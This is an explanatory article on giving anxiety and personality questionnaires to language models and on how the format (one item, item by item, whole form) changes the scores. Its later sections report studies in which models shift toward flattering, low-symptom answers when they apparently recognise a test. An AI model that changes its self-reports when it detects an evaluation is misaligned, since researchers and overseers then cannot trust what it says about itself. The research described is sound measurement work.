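# Giving psychometric questionnaires to language models: one question at a time or all at once, and what the answers show

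## What a questionnaire score is, and what changes when a chat model answers

Psychometrics is the branch of psychology that measures attributes such as anxiety, extraversion or intelligence, mostly with standard tests. Since about 2022, researchers have given many of its questionnaires to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, and scored the replies by the rules psychologists wrote for people. The results depend heavily on how the questionnaire is given. In *When AI Takes the Couch*, Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues (2025) gave ChatGPT a common anxiety questionnaire one question per turn, and its answers in one mode added up to 12 out of 21, which would count as moderate anxiety in a person. When they pasted the whole form into a single prompt, the total was 0. It is not obvious that either score describes ChatGPT.

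### From answers to a score

A self-report questionnaire is a list of questions or statements, called items, that respondents answer about themselves on a fixed scale. The GAD-7 (Generalized Anxiety Disorder 7), the questionnaire in the example, has seven items. Each names a problem, and respondents rate how often it bothered them in the last two weeks, from "Not at all" (0 points) to "Nearly every day" (3 points). *Metareasoning constraints couple narratives, affect and cognition* (2025) includes the full list, with problems such as worrying too much about different things, trouble relaxing and becoming easily annoyed. The score is the sum of the points, from 0 to 21.

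Personality inventories usually have more items and mix their directions. Agreement with a forward-keyed item raises the trait score, and agreement with a reverse-keyed item lowers it. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating and Inducing Personality in Pre-trained Language Models*, give feeling comfortable around people as a forward-keyed item for extraversion and letting things proceed at their own pace as a reverse-keyed one. On a scale from 1 to 5, the scorer subtracts the answer to a reverse-keyed item from 6. Here is an invented extraversion sheet for two respondents, where 5 means "strongly agree":

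| Statement | Keying | A's answer | A's points | B's answer | B's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I enjoy meeting new people | forward | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| I start conversations with strangers | forward | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Parties give me energy | forward | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| I keep in the background | reverse | 2 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Total | | | 16 | | 16 |

A looks like a fairly outgoing person. B agreed strongly with everything, including the statement that contradicts the other three, and may not have read any of them. Their totals are the same, and only the spread of points across the items shows the difference. With two forward-keyed and two reverse-keyed items, B would have scored 12, the midpoint of the range.

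Real models have produced answer sheets like B's. Jiang and colleagues gave BART, an early language model, 120 items that measure the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). BART's averages and spreads on all five traits exactly match those of a respondent who ticks the same extreme option 120 times. Its extraversion average was 4.00 out of 5, well above the human average of 3.41, only because more of the extraversion items are keyed in one direction than in the other.

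The GAD-7 has no reverse-keyed items, since every item names a symptom. Clinicians use its cut-off scores to screen a person as positive or place them in a severity band: 5 for mild anxiety, 10 for moderate and 15 for severe. The cut-offs come from comparing scores with diagnoses. In *A Brief Measure for Assessing Generalized Anxiety Disorder*, Spitzer, Kroenke and colleagues (2006) collected questionnaires from 2,740 patients in 15 American primary care clinics, and mental health professionals interviewed 965 of them by telephone within a week. At a cut-off of 10, the questionnaire identified 89% of people with the disorder and correctly ruled out 82% of people without it. The best cut-off depends on who is answering. *Diagnostic Validity of the Generalized Anxiety Disorder* found that it was 7 for pregnant women, and that even at that cut-off the questionnaire was less accurate.

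### Reliability, validity and what gives a score its meaning

Reliability is the consistency of a test, either between its items or between repeated administrations. The usual measure of consistency between items is Cronbach's alpha. It expresses how much of the variation in respondents' total scores comes from the items rising and falling together, adjusted for the number of items. Alpha is near 0 when the items are unrelated and 1 when they move in perfect step. *Psychometric evaluation and community norms of the GAD-7* (Kliem, Sachser and colleagues, 2025) reports an alpha of 0.90 in a representative sample of 2,519 people in Germany.

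Alpha needs respondents who differ from one another, and a single model is only one respondent. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model psychometrics*, a systematic review of the field, describe the common workaround, in which researchers prompt one model with many personas or rewordings and treat the results as a population. A high alpha then means that answers to the questionnaire's items vary together across those prompts, rather than across different people.

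Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the attribute it is supposed to measure. The evidence for the GAD-7 includes its agreement with the interviews and with other anxiety measures. *Depression, anxiety and their comorbidity in the Swedish general population* reports a correlation of 0.72 between the GAD-7 and the Beck Anxiety Inventory, and one of 0.83 between repeated administrations of the GAD-7.

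A test can be reliable without being valid. Suppose a thousand people ignore the wording of the GAD-7 and each ticks a favourite column from top to bottom. Each person gives the same answer to every item, so alpha is 1. If they keep the same favourites, a retest gives the same totals, but those totals measure column preference instead of anxiety. Language models may show a less extreme version of this problem. Ye and colleagues found that alphas above 0.8 are common when models take multiple-choice personality tests. Yet *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) cites two studies that used factor analysis, a method for finding groups of items that rise and fall together, and in both the groups looked arbitrary and did not match the human traits.

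A person's score can be interpreted using a good deal of evidence from outside the test. Norms show how it compares with other people's scores. In the German sample of Kliem and colleagues, 47.8% of people scored 0 on the GAD-7, 81.3% scored 4 or less, and only about 2.5% scored 12 or more. One of ChatGPT's two totals therefore corresponds to an unusually anxious person, and the other to the most common result in the population. Personality differences between people last for years, though symptoms vary more, as one would expect of a scale that covers two weeks. Scores are also related to behaviour outside the test. *Quantifying AI Psychology* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which personality predicts career choices and criminal behaviour.

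None of this automatically applies to a chat model. Clinicians cannot interview a sample of language models to find out which ones really have an anxiety disorder, so no cut-off exists for them. Khadangi and colleagues therefore use the human bands only as reference points and state that the bands do not establish a diagnosis.

### Two distortions that can look the same

Social desirability bias is a shift of answers towards what people admire or consider healthy. Response bias is a tendency to pick one end of the scale, or one labelled option such as "A", whatever the item says. A respondent who wants to look good agrees with the forward-keyed item "I finish what I start" and disagrees with the reverse-keyed item "I leave work undone", while a respondent with a strong response bias gives both the same answer. Reverse-keyed items therefore expose response bias, but they do little to reveal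 social desirability bias, because a respondent who wants to look good answers as consistently as one who is conscientious.

The GAD-7 lacks even this check. "Not at all" is the first option, the lowest number and the healthiest answer. Seven zeros could come from a respondent who is calm, one who wants to appear well, or one who always ticks the first box. It is safer to call them low-symptom answers, meaning those at or near the healthy end of a clinical scale, whatever produced them.

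### How a chat model produces an answer

A language model is a neural network that predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Given the tokens so far, x_<t, it assigns a probability P(x_t | x_<t) to every possible next token x_t. Software picks a token, appends it to the text, and the network predicts again.

The context is the text a model works from when it writes a reply. It consists of the instructions, the user's messages and the model's own earlier replies. The context window is the maximum amount of text the model can process at once. Chat software arranges the context in turns, with each user message followed by a model reply. Within one conversation, the reply to the fifth item of a questionnaire can depend on the first four items and their answers, because they are still in the context. A new conversation starts without them, unless the product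 has a memory feature that copies material from earlier conversations.

Software usually picks each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Suppose a model gives "0" a probability of 60% and "1" a probability of 40% on each of the seven GAD-7 items. If the software samples from those probabilities, the total score will vary from run to run and average 2.8. At temperature 0, the software always takes the most likely token, so the total is 0 every time and doesn't reflect the 40% probability of "1" on each item.

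Developers train these models in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict large amounts of text from websites, books and articles, and so learns to continue text in almost any voice, including an anxious one. Post-training then uses human examples and feedback to make it follow instructions and reply like a helpful assistant. Recent models typically score high in openness and agreeableness and low in neuroticism, which Ye and colleagues attribute to post-training.

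### From the first tests to 2026

Ye and colleagues trace the idea of testing machines this way to a 1964 program that solved parts of intelligence tests. Questionnaires about symptoms and personality could not be used until models could hold a conversation. In January 2022, Shan, Zhang and colleagues gave four chatbots the GAD-7 and three other scales in *Mental Health Assessment for the Chatbots*. They tried both starting a new conversation for every question and asking all the questions in one conversation, and had annotators match the free replies to the answer options. Average GAD-7 scores were between 11.5 and 15.5, and no chatbot's score differed by much more than two points between the two procedures. That April, in *Estimating the Personality of White-Box Language Models*, Karra, Nguyen and Tulabandhula prompted models with fifty Big Five statements and used a second model to classify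 what they wrote. In June, Jiang and colleagues used multiple-choice items and compared the models' answers with those of 619,150 people. They concluded that models with post-training exhibit personality, although the answers of GPT-3.5, one of their two main examples, were much less consistent on openness than those of the average person. In December, *Identifying and Manipulating the Personality Traits of Language Models* placed two small models, BERT and GPT-2, on percentile scales drawn from about a million people. The review by Ye and colleagues covers far more kinds of instruments, including scales for narcissism and psychopathy, cultural values, moral judgement and political attitudes. In November 2026, Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues reported on 22 models and 11 inventories, including the GAD-7, in *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?*. They gave each inventory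 as a complete questionnaire in a single prompt.

### Three assumptions that may fail

Scoring a model as if it were a person assumes a stable respondent, one who describes the same self on each occasion. Li and colleagues note that self-report also assumes a respondent with agency, whereas a model's answers reflect the many characters in its training text. The evidence on stability is mixed. Fedorinina and colleagues repeated each questionnaire at several temperatures and found that scores on two large personality inventories barely changed, while scores on anxiety and depression scales varied most, which resembles the human pattern. But their measure of variation divides the spread of scores by the average score, so it can become very large when the average is close to zero. They urge caution about such values, though they do not think small averages explain all of the variation. They also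 used only one format, so the scores that were stable in their study may not be stable across formats.

The items also have to apply to the respondent. One GAD-7 item is about being so restless over the last two weeks that it is hard to sit still, but a language model has no body and no last two weeks to report on. "Not at all" may therefore be literally true without being a sign of health. Khadangi and colleagues adapted such wording, changing "over the past week" to "over your recent interactions with users". This is sensible, but it creates a new item, and the human norms were established with the original wording. Li and colleagues went further and left emotional variability out of their test battery, arguing that human emotions arise from biological mechanisms that models lack.

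Finally, a score assumes that the respondent has not studied the test. Researchers use the term data contamination when test items were already in a model's training data. The GAD-7 is short, free and widely available online, often with its scoring key. Dartmouth-Hitchcock (2021), an American health system, posts a copy with the cut-offs of 5, 10 and 15 printed below the questions. Most patients have never looked at the key, but a model trained on web text has probably processed it together with the questions many times.

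## What the model can see in each format

The test format determines how much of the questionnaire is in the model's context when it answers, and whether its own earlier answers are there too. This matters because a model that has processed the GAD-7 and its scoring key many times can use that knowledge only if something in the context points to it. A single sentence about trouble relaxing does little to identify the GAD-7, but all seven symptoms in their published order, under the published instructions, identify it almost unmistakably.

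### From one item to the whole form

In isolated-item administration, the researcher puts each item in a new conversation. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 50 models 45 questionnaires this way. Each request held one item, the answer scale and the questionnaire's original instructions, and asked for a single integer. The model had no access to the other items or to its earlier answers, but instructions can still reveal that an item comes from a psychological test. Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, opened every isolated prompt by telling the model it was taking part in a psychological evaluation.

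In item-by-item administration, the researcher gives the model one item per turn within a single conversation. When the model answers the third item, it can see the first two, its answers to them, and anything else discussed earlier in the conversation. Khadangi and colleagues got ChatGPT's score of 12 in this format.

Researchers use phrases such as "item by item" and "one question at a time" both when the model can see its earlier answers and when it can't, so a reader can't tell from the phrase alone which procedure was used. Tosato and colleagues asked their questions "sequentially, one by one" and normally kept the history, but they also ran a version without it.

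Batch administration puts several items, but not the whole questionnaire, in one prompt. A batch may be an arbitrary group of items, a subscale (a set of items that measure one attribute), or a complete instrument from a larger survey. If each batch starts a new conversation, the model can't see the previous batches or its answers to them.

When the whole questionnaire is given at once, the model can see every item before it gives its first answer. It still writes its answers one after another, so when it writes the seventh, the first six are in its context.

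| Format | Other items in view | Earlier answers in view | Earlier talk in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated item | none | none | none |
| Item by item | those already asked | all | all |
| Batches in one conversation | earlier batches and the current one | all | all |
| New conversation for each batch, subscale or instrument | the rest of that group | those in the same group | none |
| Whole questionnaire | all | all | only if the form arrives mid-conversation |

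### The formats as probabilities

Let q_i be the i-th item and a_i the model's answer to it. The instructions and any earlier talk also affect the answers, but the formulas leave them out for simplicity. With isolated items, the probability of a complete answer sheet is a product of separate terms:

P(a_1, …, a_n) = ∏ P(a_i | q_i)

With one item per turn in a single conversation, each answer also depends on what came before:

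P(a_1, …, a_n) = ∏ P(a_i | q_1, …, q_i, a_1, …, a_(i−1))

With the whole form in one prompt, the later items come in as well:

P(a_1, …, a_n) = ∏ P(a_i | q_1, …, q_n, a_1, …, a_(i−1))

For a batch in a new conversation, the last formula applies with the batch in place of the questionnaire.

In the isolated format, no answer depends on any other item or answer, so the order of the items can't matter. The model can recognise the test only from the single item and the instructions, and it can't deliberately keep its answers consistent or repeat a pattern. In a conversation it can do both, and each new item makes the test easier to recognise. When the model gets the whole form at once, it can recognise the test before giving its first answer.

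The two formats differ most at the first item, where the item-by-item model sees only what it would see if the item were given in isolation. At the last item, where i = n, the second and third formulas condition on the same variables, but the earlier answers may still differ. A model that reports mild symptoms on four items and only then recognises the GAD-7 has those four answers in its context, and a sudden run of zeros would be inconsistent with them.

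Suppose a model answers three GAD-7 items, about worrying too much, trouble relaxing and becoming easily annoyed, with the following invented probabilities. When it gets each item in isolation, it answers 0 with 60% probability and 1 with 40%. When it gets the items one at a time in a conversation, its first answer has the same probabilities, but it then repeats its previous answer 90% of the time. When it gets all three items together, it identifies them as an anxiety questionnaire, and its probability of starting with 0 rises to 90%, while its rate of repeating the previous answer stays at 90%.

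| Format | Chance of 0, 0, 0 | Chance of 1, 1, 1 | Average total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated item | 21.6% | 6.4% | 1.20 |
| Item by item | 48.6% | 32.4% | 1.26 |
| Whole questionnaire | 72.9% | 8.1% | 0.52 |

Moving from isolated items to a conversation barely changes the average, but the share of uniform answer sheets rises from 28% to 81%. Comparing only averages would not reveal this change, and the test would look more reliable by Cronbach's alpha calculated over many runs. The average falls in the last row only because the example assumes that recognition makes a healthy first answer more likely.

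The formulas also leave out the reasoning that many recent models write before they reply, which becomes part of the context. When given the whole questionnaire at once, such a model can choose all its answers in that reasoning before it writes the first one.

### What earlier answers and item order do

Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *CAPE*, gave seven older models, including GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo, a 120-item Big Five test both as isolated items and in one conversation. They ran each test three times, varying details such as the order of the answer options, and counted the items on which all three runs agreed. When the option order varied, GPT-4-Turbo gave the same answer in all three runs on 45% of isolated items and 91% of items in a conversation. When the wording of the instructions varied instead, its agreement was lower with the conversation history, at 32.5% compared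 with 52.5% for isolated items.

Sandhan and colleagues then replaced every earlier answer in the conversation with the middle option, which their models normally chose only two or three times in 120 items. GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo then chose it 30 to 35 times. Gemini-1.5-Flash and Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, switched to it completely. The researchers conclude that the GPT models kept relying on an intrinsic personality, while the other two answered purely from the history. The second claim is better supported. The GPT models may have changed less because they responded more to the content of each item, which does not require a personality. If a model copies its earlier answers, close agreement between runs is weak evidence of a stable trait. Copying also pushes forward-keyed and reverse-keyed answers in the same direction, which is the pattern that *Apparent Psychological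 Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) uses to separate response bias from traits.

Tosato and colleagues paraphrased the items in many ways, measured how much the answers varied, and found that the effect of history depends on a model's size. Keeping the history made answers more variable in 19 models with fewer than 50 billion parameters (the numbers a network learns in training), and less variable in four larger ones. In an earlier study, *Personality at Scale* (2024), Tosato, Lemay and colleagues had found that history generally increased variability, but reduced it in large models that received one question at a time. Copying may explain the result for small models. If a model relies heavily on its earlier answers, one unusual answer near the start can affect the rest of the test, and runs that begin differently diverge. But four large models are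 too few to show at what size the effect reverses.

Item order can matter only when items share a context. Tosato and colleagues gave models 71 items from a Big Five inventory and a test of Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy, in 250 random orders. They kept the conversation history and set the temperature to 0. Even in models with more than 400 billion parameters, answers to the same item had a standard deviation above 0.3 on a five-point scale. A model that answers 4 nine times out of ten and 5 the tenth time has a standard deviation of 0.3. Calling this substantial instability, as the researchers do, seems a little strong for a score that averages many items, unless the answers all move together, as they might in a conversation.

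Sandhan and colleagues compared items in random order, rotated through the five traits, and grouped by trait. The GPT models' profiles stayed about the same, but those of Gemini-1.5-Flash and Llama-3.1-8B changed considerably, especially with grouped items. This fits the falsification experiment, since grouping lets the first answer in a block influence the answers to many similar items.

An average can also hide a large effect on a few items. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (2026) tested pairs of yes-or-no questions in both orders. For one pair, both answers were always "no" in one order, but both were "yes" 38.7% of the time in the other. The answers to several other pairs barely changed.

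Unrelated conversation may also affect the answers, though the evidence conflicts. In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026), models played patients and answered an eating-disorder questionnaire. Their scores hardly varied between independent conversations, but in four of five models they rose during a neutral nine-exchange dialogue. *Stable Personas* (2026), by contrast, reports almost no drift in the self-reports of simulated people, with average changes of at most 0.20 points between the sixth and eighteenth turns. Steady questionnaire scores don't guarantee steady behaviour, however, since observer ratings of the most intense personas fell by 2.7 to 4.0 points, depending on how the prompt described the persona.

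### 68 items in one, three or twelve calls

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, directly tested the effect of splitting a questionnaire. They used a 68-item survey about attitudes to change at work, work engagement and job performance, which 263 Lithuanian employees had answered in 2020. They asked models to answer as particular employees. Each prompt began with a profile of the employee, with details such as age, education, role and sector. It then gave the answer scale and the items, but not the names of the attributes the items measure.

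In the main format, a single call contained all 68 items. The alternatives split the items into three calls, roughly one per instrument, or twelve calls, one per subscale. Every call repeated the profile, but the model could not see the items and answers from other calls. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė compare the twelve-call version to a survey on a series of short pages, but a person taking such a survey remembers the previous pages. Twelve batches in one conversation would be a closer equivalent.

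The comparison covered five models and 30 profiles of simulated employees. The effect size for each subscale is the average change from the single-call score, divided by the standard deviation of the changes across the 30 employees. This is a paired version of Cohen's d. The table gives its average absolute value over the twelve subscales.

| Model | Three calls | Twelve calls |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.29 | 1.26 |
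| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.24 | 0.28 |

Some of this is noise. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė estimate from repeated runs in the same format that chance alone would produce values of about 0.09 with 100 profiles. This noise shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so it should be about 0.16 with 30 profiles, and all ten values are higher than that. Splitting the survey more finely increased the difference in four models, by far the most in Llama 4 Maverick, but slightly reduced it in Claude Opus 4.7.

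The d values don't show how far the scores moved on the answer scale. If the simulated employees' scores rise by an average of 0.1 points, d is 1 when the standard deviation of the rises is 0.1, but only 0.2 when it is 0.5. Llama's 1.26 could be a small but very uniform shift. Because the averages use absolute values, they also don't show whether scores rose or fell.

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė conclude that splitting the survey makes the personas less consistent. But they use the single-call answers as the reference, and answers that differ from those are not necessarily worse. Showing that they are worse would require comparing both formats with the real employees' answers, which the paper does not report for the split versions. The twelve-call version also makes two changes at once. It removes most of the survey from each call and puts items on the same attribute next to each other.

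The experiment is good evidence that format affects recent models' answers, even when the prompt doesn't name what the test measures. It is much weaker evidence about a chatbot that describes itself. These models answered as assigned human personas, with the same profile in every call and an instruction not to adjust their answers for social desirability. The items were about work, and few people would want to hide their views on organisational change in an anonymous survey. The results therefore can't show whether seeing a whole symptom form at once leads a model to report fewer symptoms.

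### Settings that change along with the format

Changing the format usually requires changing other details too, such as whether the model replies with one digit for a single item or a list of answers for a whole form. These details can affect scores by themselves, so a fair comparison of formats keeps as many of them fixed as possible.

Sandhan and colleagues, for example, varied the order of the answer options, listing the five from A to E, in reverse and in a scrambled order. When items were asked in isolation, GPT-3.5-Turbo gave the same answer in all three versions on only 12% of items, and Llama-3.1-8B on 8%. Agreement rose to 59% and 26% in a conversation, but each conversation used one option order throughout, so earlier answers could have made later ones more consistent.

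Researchers also have to turn replies into numbers. *R.U.Psycho?* (Schelb, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) compared three prompts: plain instructions like those for a human respondent, instructions adapted to language models, and a version that required JSON, a structured data format. Rule-based software matched each reply to the answer option that shared the most words or numbers with it. It could not match 1.99% of replies to the plain prompt and 1.17% of replies to the JSON prompt. With JSON, no model refused to answer. This makes the data more complete, but not necessarily more valid, because a model that would otherwise have objected that it has no body has to pick a number instead, and the data don't include the objection.

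How researchers handle failed replies can change what the model sees. When a reply was incomplete or out of range, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė resent the request with the faulty reply and a stricter reminder, so the second answer had a longer context than the others. This probably mattered little in their main experiment, where 99.2% of the calls that reached a model ended with a complete set of answers, but it could matter for a questionnaire that prompts many refusals. Tosato and colleagues discarded the entire run if any answer was invalid, which happened in at most 0.35% of runs.

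A researcher can read the probability that the network assigns to each answer token instead of collecting written answers. In the earlier example of a model with a 40% chance of answering 1, this would reveal the 40% that temperature 0 hides. But the model might have started its reply with some other word, and the most likely first token doesn't always match the answer it would have written. Schelb and colleagues used written replies because other researchers had found problems of this kind. In a conversation, the probabilities for the seventh GAD-7 item also apply to only one set of six earlier answers, and with four options per item there are 4^6 = 4,096 possible sets.

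The effect of temperature depends on the format. With isolated items, a random answer affects only its own item. In a conversation or a whole form, it stays in the context and can influence every answer after it. Plisiecki and colleagues used a temperature of 1 with isolated items. They reasoned that independent noise would make common patterns across questionnaires harder to find, so any they found would be more convincing. Even a temperature of 0 does not guarantee identical answers. Sandhan and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-Turbo isolated items in three identical runs at that setting, and its answers matched on only 87% of the items.

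Tosato and colleagues found that reasoning usually made answers more variable from run to run, although it also led most of the GPT-OSS and Qwen3 models they tested to assign a higher probability to the answers they gave. Both can happen because a model that has written an argument for "agree" is almost certain to give that answer, but it may write a different argument in the next run. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė compared minimal and high reasoning effort in six models and found clear shifts in two, with an average d of 0.37 for GPT-5.4 and 0.31 for Claude Opus 4.7. These effects were about as large as those of splitting the survey into three calls for the same two models.

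Researchers often reword items that assume the respondent has a body, moods or a calendar. Tosato and colleagues changed "Is depressed, blue" to "Focuses on negative aspects" and "Worries a lot" to "Focuses on potential problems". The new questionnaires produced about as much variability as the originals, so inappropriate wording is probably not the main cause of unstable answers. But an assistant that reviews code ought to focus on potential problems, so a high score on the reworded item could reflect competence rather than neuroticism. Plisiecki and colleagues kept the original items and changed the instructions. In one condition, they asked models to answer as themselves, using "functional analogs" of human experiences. They had prepared this prompt in case too many models refused to answer the neutral version, but the neutral version worked well enough that they used the other prompt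 only to check their results.

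## How scores shift as more questions share a prompt

When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė split their work survey into parts, the answers changed, but few of the items had an obviously admirable answer. Salecha, Ireland and colleagues ran a cleaner test in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (*PNAS Nexus*, 2024). They gave models a Big Five questionnaire, on which some answers are clearly more flattering than others, and changed the number of items per prompt while keeping the instructions almost the same. The newest models they tested date from early 2024, so all of them are several generations old.

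### From one item to twenty

The questionnaire has 100 statements, which respondents rate from 1 to 5. The models received nearly the same instructions as people do, plus a request to reply with exactly as many numbers as the prompt had items. Salecha and colleagues started a new chat session for each batch, so a complete questionnaire took 100 sessions with one item per prompt (isolated-item administration) or five sessions with 20 items per prompt. They ran 30 trials per model.

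As the number of questions per prompt grew, GPT-4's scores on all five traits moved in the direction people generally consider desirable. Its neuroticism score fell from 2.87 with one question per prompt to 2.02 with 20. Its scores for openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness rose by about 0.75 points on average.

To show how large these shifts are, Salecha and colleagues divided them by the standard deviation of human scores:

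shift in human standard deviations = (score with 20 items − score with 1 item) / human standard deviation

Neuroticism falls from 2.87 to 2.02, a drop of 0.85 points. The human standard deviation is about 0.77, so this is a drop of 1.10 standard deviations. If human scores follow a normal distribution, this is like moving from the middle of the population to a point where about 86% of people are more neurotic. The other four traits rise by an average of 1.22 standard deviations, so the average size of the shift across all five traits is (4 × 1.22 + 1.10) / 5 = 1.20 standard deviations.

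The size of the drop in standard deviations depends on the human sample used for the conversion. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* lists a human standard deviation of 0.88 for neuroticism on a different Big Five questionnaire. With that value, the drop would be 0.97 standard deviations, which is still large.

### Eight models compared

To compare models, Salecha and colleagues asked questions one at a time and in batches of ten. The table gives the average absolute shift across the five traits.

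| Model | Shift in points | Shift in human standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| text-davinci-002 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.41 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| GPT-4 | 0.71 | 1.06 |

GPT-4's scores shifted by 1.06 with ten items per prompt, almost 90% of the shift with 20. The shift toward desirable answers therefore grows quickly at first and then levels off as more items are added. We would expect this pattern if a few items were enough to reveal the questionnaire's purpose, though other explanations could produce the same curve.

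Salecha and colleagues conclude that larger and more recent models are more biased. This holds within each of the three families with more than one model, but size and training usually change together. The two Llama models are an exception, because both versions had 70 billion parameters. The shift rose from 0.18 to 0.98 between them, so some other difference, probably in training, must be responsible. The two Claude models belong to the same generation, so that comparison says more about size. (The methods section dates all the experiments to between August and December 2023, which can't be right for Claude 3 and Llama 3, both released in 2024.)

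A 2024 study by Tosato and colleagues also links model size to desirable answers. It used the Eysenck Personality Questionnaire, which includes a "lie scale" designed to catch people who claim to have no ordinary faults. Larger models scored higher on this scale when they answered as a helpful assistant. A high score suggests exaggeration in a person, but a language model's denial that it has ever stolen anything may be accurate.

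### Evidence that the models recognise a test

Salecha and colleagues think models infer that they are taking a personality test and adjust their answers. They first tested whether models could identify a personality survey from five randomly chosen items. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 did so with over 90% accuracy, compared with 55% for PaLM 2 and 45% for GPT-3.5.

Models that were better at identifying the survey also tended to shift more, but the relation is loose. PaLM 2 identified the survey more often than GPT-3.5 and shifted less. The models with over 90% accuracy were also the newest, so almost any property that newer models share would correlate with the shift. Also, a model that can name a survey when asked may not identify it when asked only for ratings. This problem applies to most tests of whether a model recognizes a questionnaire.

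When Salecha and colleagues gave GPT-4 one item per prompt and told it that it was completing a Big Five personality survey, its scores moved towards the desirable end by roughly as much as when it saw five items without this explanation. The prompt contained no other items or earlier answers, so telling the model about the test was enough to change its scores.

It is less clear why that information has this effect. The model may be responding to the prospect of evaluation. But the words "Big Five personality survey" may also make it more likely to continue in the style of texts where people describe themselves favourably, without inferring that it is being tested. Researchers could test these explanations with prompts that name the survey but say that nobody will score the answers, or that name a survey on a neutral subject. Naming the test probably doesn't account for the whole shift, because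 its effect matched that of a batch of five questions, and GPT-4's scores were still moving slightly between 10 and 20.

Salecha and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4 simply agreed with more statements as the batches grew. They made one version of the questionnaire with only forward-keyed items and another with only reverse-keyed items, written with negations. Greater agreement alone would have reversed the shift in the reverse-keyed version. The shift stayed in the desirable direction but shrank to 0.37 points (0.54 human standard deviations), compared with 0.76 points in the forward-keyed version and 0.81 in the standard one.

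Averaging the two one-directional versions cancels a uniform tendency to agree and leaves a shift of about 0.57 points, so agreement probably explains some of the effect but not most. The standard questionnaire mixes both directions, so its shift should have been between those of the one-directional versions. It was larger than both, so the rewording probably had an effect of its own.

Paraphrasing the items by hand left the shift about the same, so GPT-4 was probably not just reproducing memorised answers to the exact wording. The shift also changed little across temperatures from 0 to 1.2, or when the items were shuffled within each trait or shuffled completely instead of kept in their original order.

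The result on order does not necessarily contradict the later finding by Tosato and colleagues that reordering can shift scores considerably, because the two studies measured different things. Salecha and colleagues compared the average shift under three ordering methods, while Tosato and colleagues measured how much the answer to each item varied over 250 orders. The average can stay the same if some orders raise an answer and others lower it. Tosato and colleagues also kept earlier answers to the same questionnaire in the conversation, so those answers had more opportunity to influence later ones.

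Salecha and colleagues report that the answers were reliable, with a Cronbach's alpha above 0.93 for all items together. This is less impressive than it sounds, because alpha rises with the number of items. For n items with an average correlation of r, alpha is about nr / (1 + (n − 1)r), so with 100 items, an average correlation of only 0.12 gives 0.93. A general tendency to answer all the items more or less favourably would also raise alpha for the combined questionnaire, even though the five traits are supposed to be largely separate.

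### What else a larger batch changes

Putting 20 items in a prompt instead of one makes the prompt longer, lets the model compare items, and puts up to 19 of its own earlier answers in the context. The naming experiment shows that none of these changes is necessary for a shift towards desirable answers, but they may still affect the answers when they occur.

Earlier answers can strongly affect later ones. When Sandhan and colleagues planted middle-option answers in a conversation, later answers moved to the middle, although the test was just as easy to recognise. When they let GPT-3.5-Turbo see more of the recent questions and answers, its answers gradually approached those it gave with the full history. A favourable first answer in a batch of 20 could therefore make the next ones more favourable, whether or not the model has recognised the test.

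Comparing answers by their position in the batch could help to separate these explanations. The model gives its first answer with all 20 items in the context but no earlier answers to copy. If first answers were as favourable as later ones, copying could not be the main cause, but if answers became more favourable towards the end of the batch, copying probably contributed. The data from Salecha and colleagues' randomised batches are online and would allow this comparison.

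In the experiment, the model had the whole batch of questions in its context before it answered any of them. Stanford HAI's summary for general readers, *Large language models just want to be liked*, gives the mistaken impression that a model works out the purpose of the survey after answering a handful of questions.

### Later models and health questionnaires

No published study appears to have repeated the series of batch sizes on models from 2025 or 2026. The closest is O'Malley (2026), *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models*, which compared isolated items with whole questionnaires. Its data are from April 2025, but all four models were 2024 versions. With only two formats, the study can't show how the effect grows with each added item.

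O'Malley used the GAD-7 and three other questionnaires. The PHQ-9 measures depression on a scale from 0 to 27, the AUDIT measures hazardous drinking, and the FANTASTIC assessment measures lifestyle, with higher scores meaning a healthier one. O'Malley prompted each model to imagine being a random member of the public and collected 100 complete answer sheets for each combination of model, questionnaire and format. The table shows the average score with isolated items, then with the whole questionnaire.

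| Model | GAD-7 | PHQ-9 | AUDIT | FANTASTIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 15.8 → 7.7 | 17.5 → 5.6 | 2.5 → 5.2 | 61.6 → 75.2 |
| GPT-4o | 13.0 → 7.6 | 13.5 → 7.3 | 3.0 → 2.7 | 64.4 → 72.6 |
| o1-mini | 14.1 → 8.5 | 14.6 → 8.7 | 13.1 → 10.3 | 60.9 → 72.8 |
| o1 | 13.3 → 10.1 | 13.5 → 11.2 | 11.7 → 7.2 | 59.6 → 70.8 |
| Human average | about 3 | about 3 | 3.8 | 73.9 |

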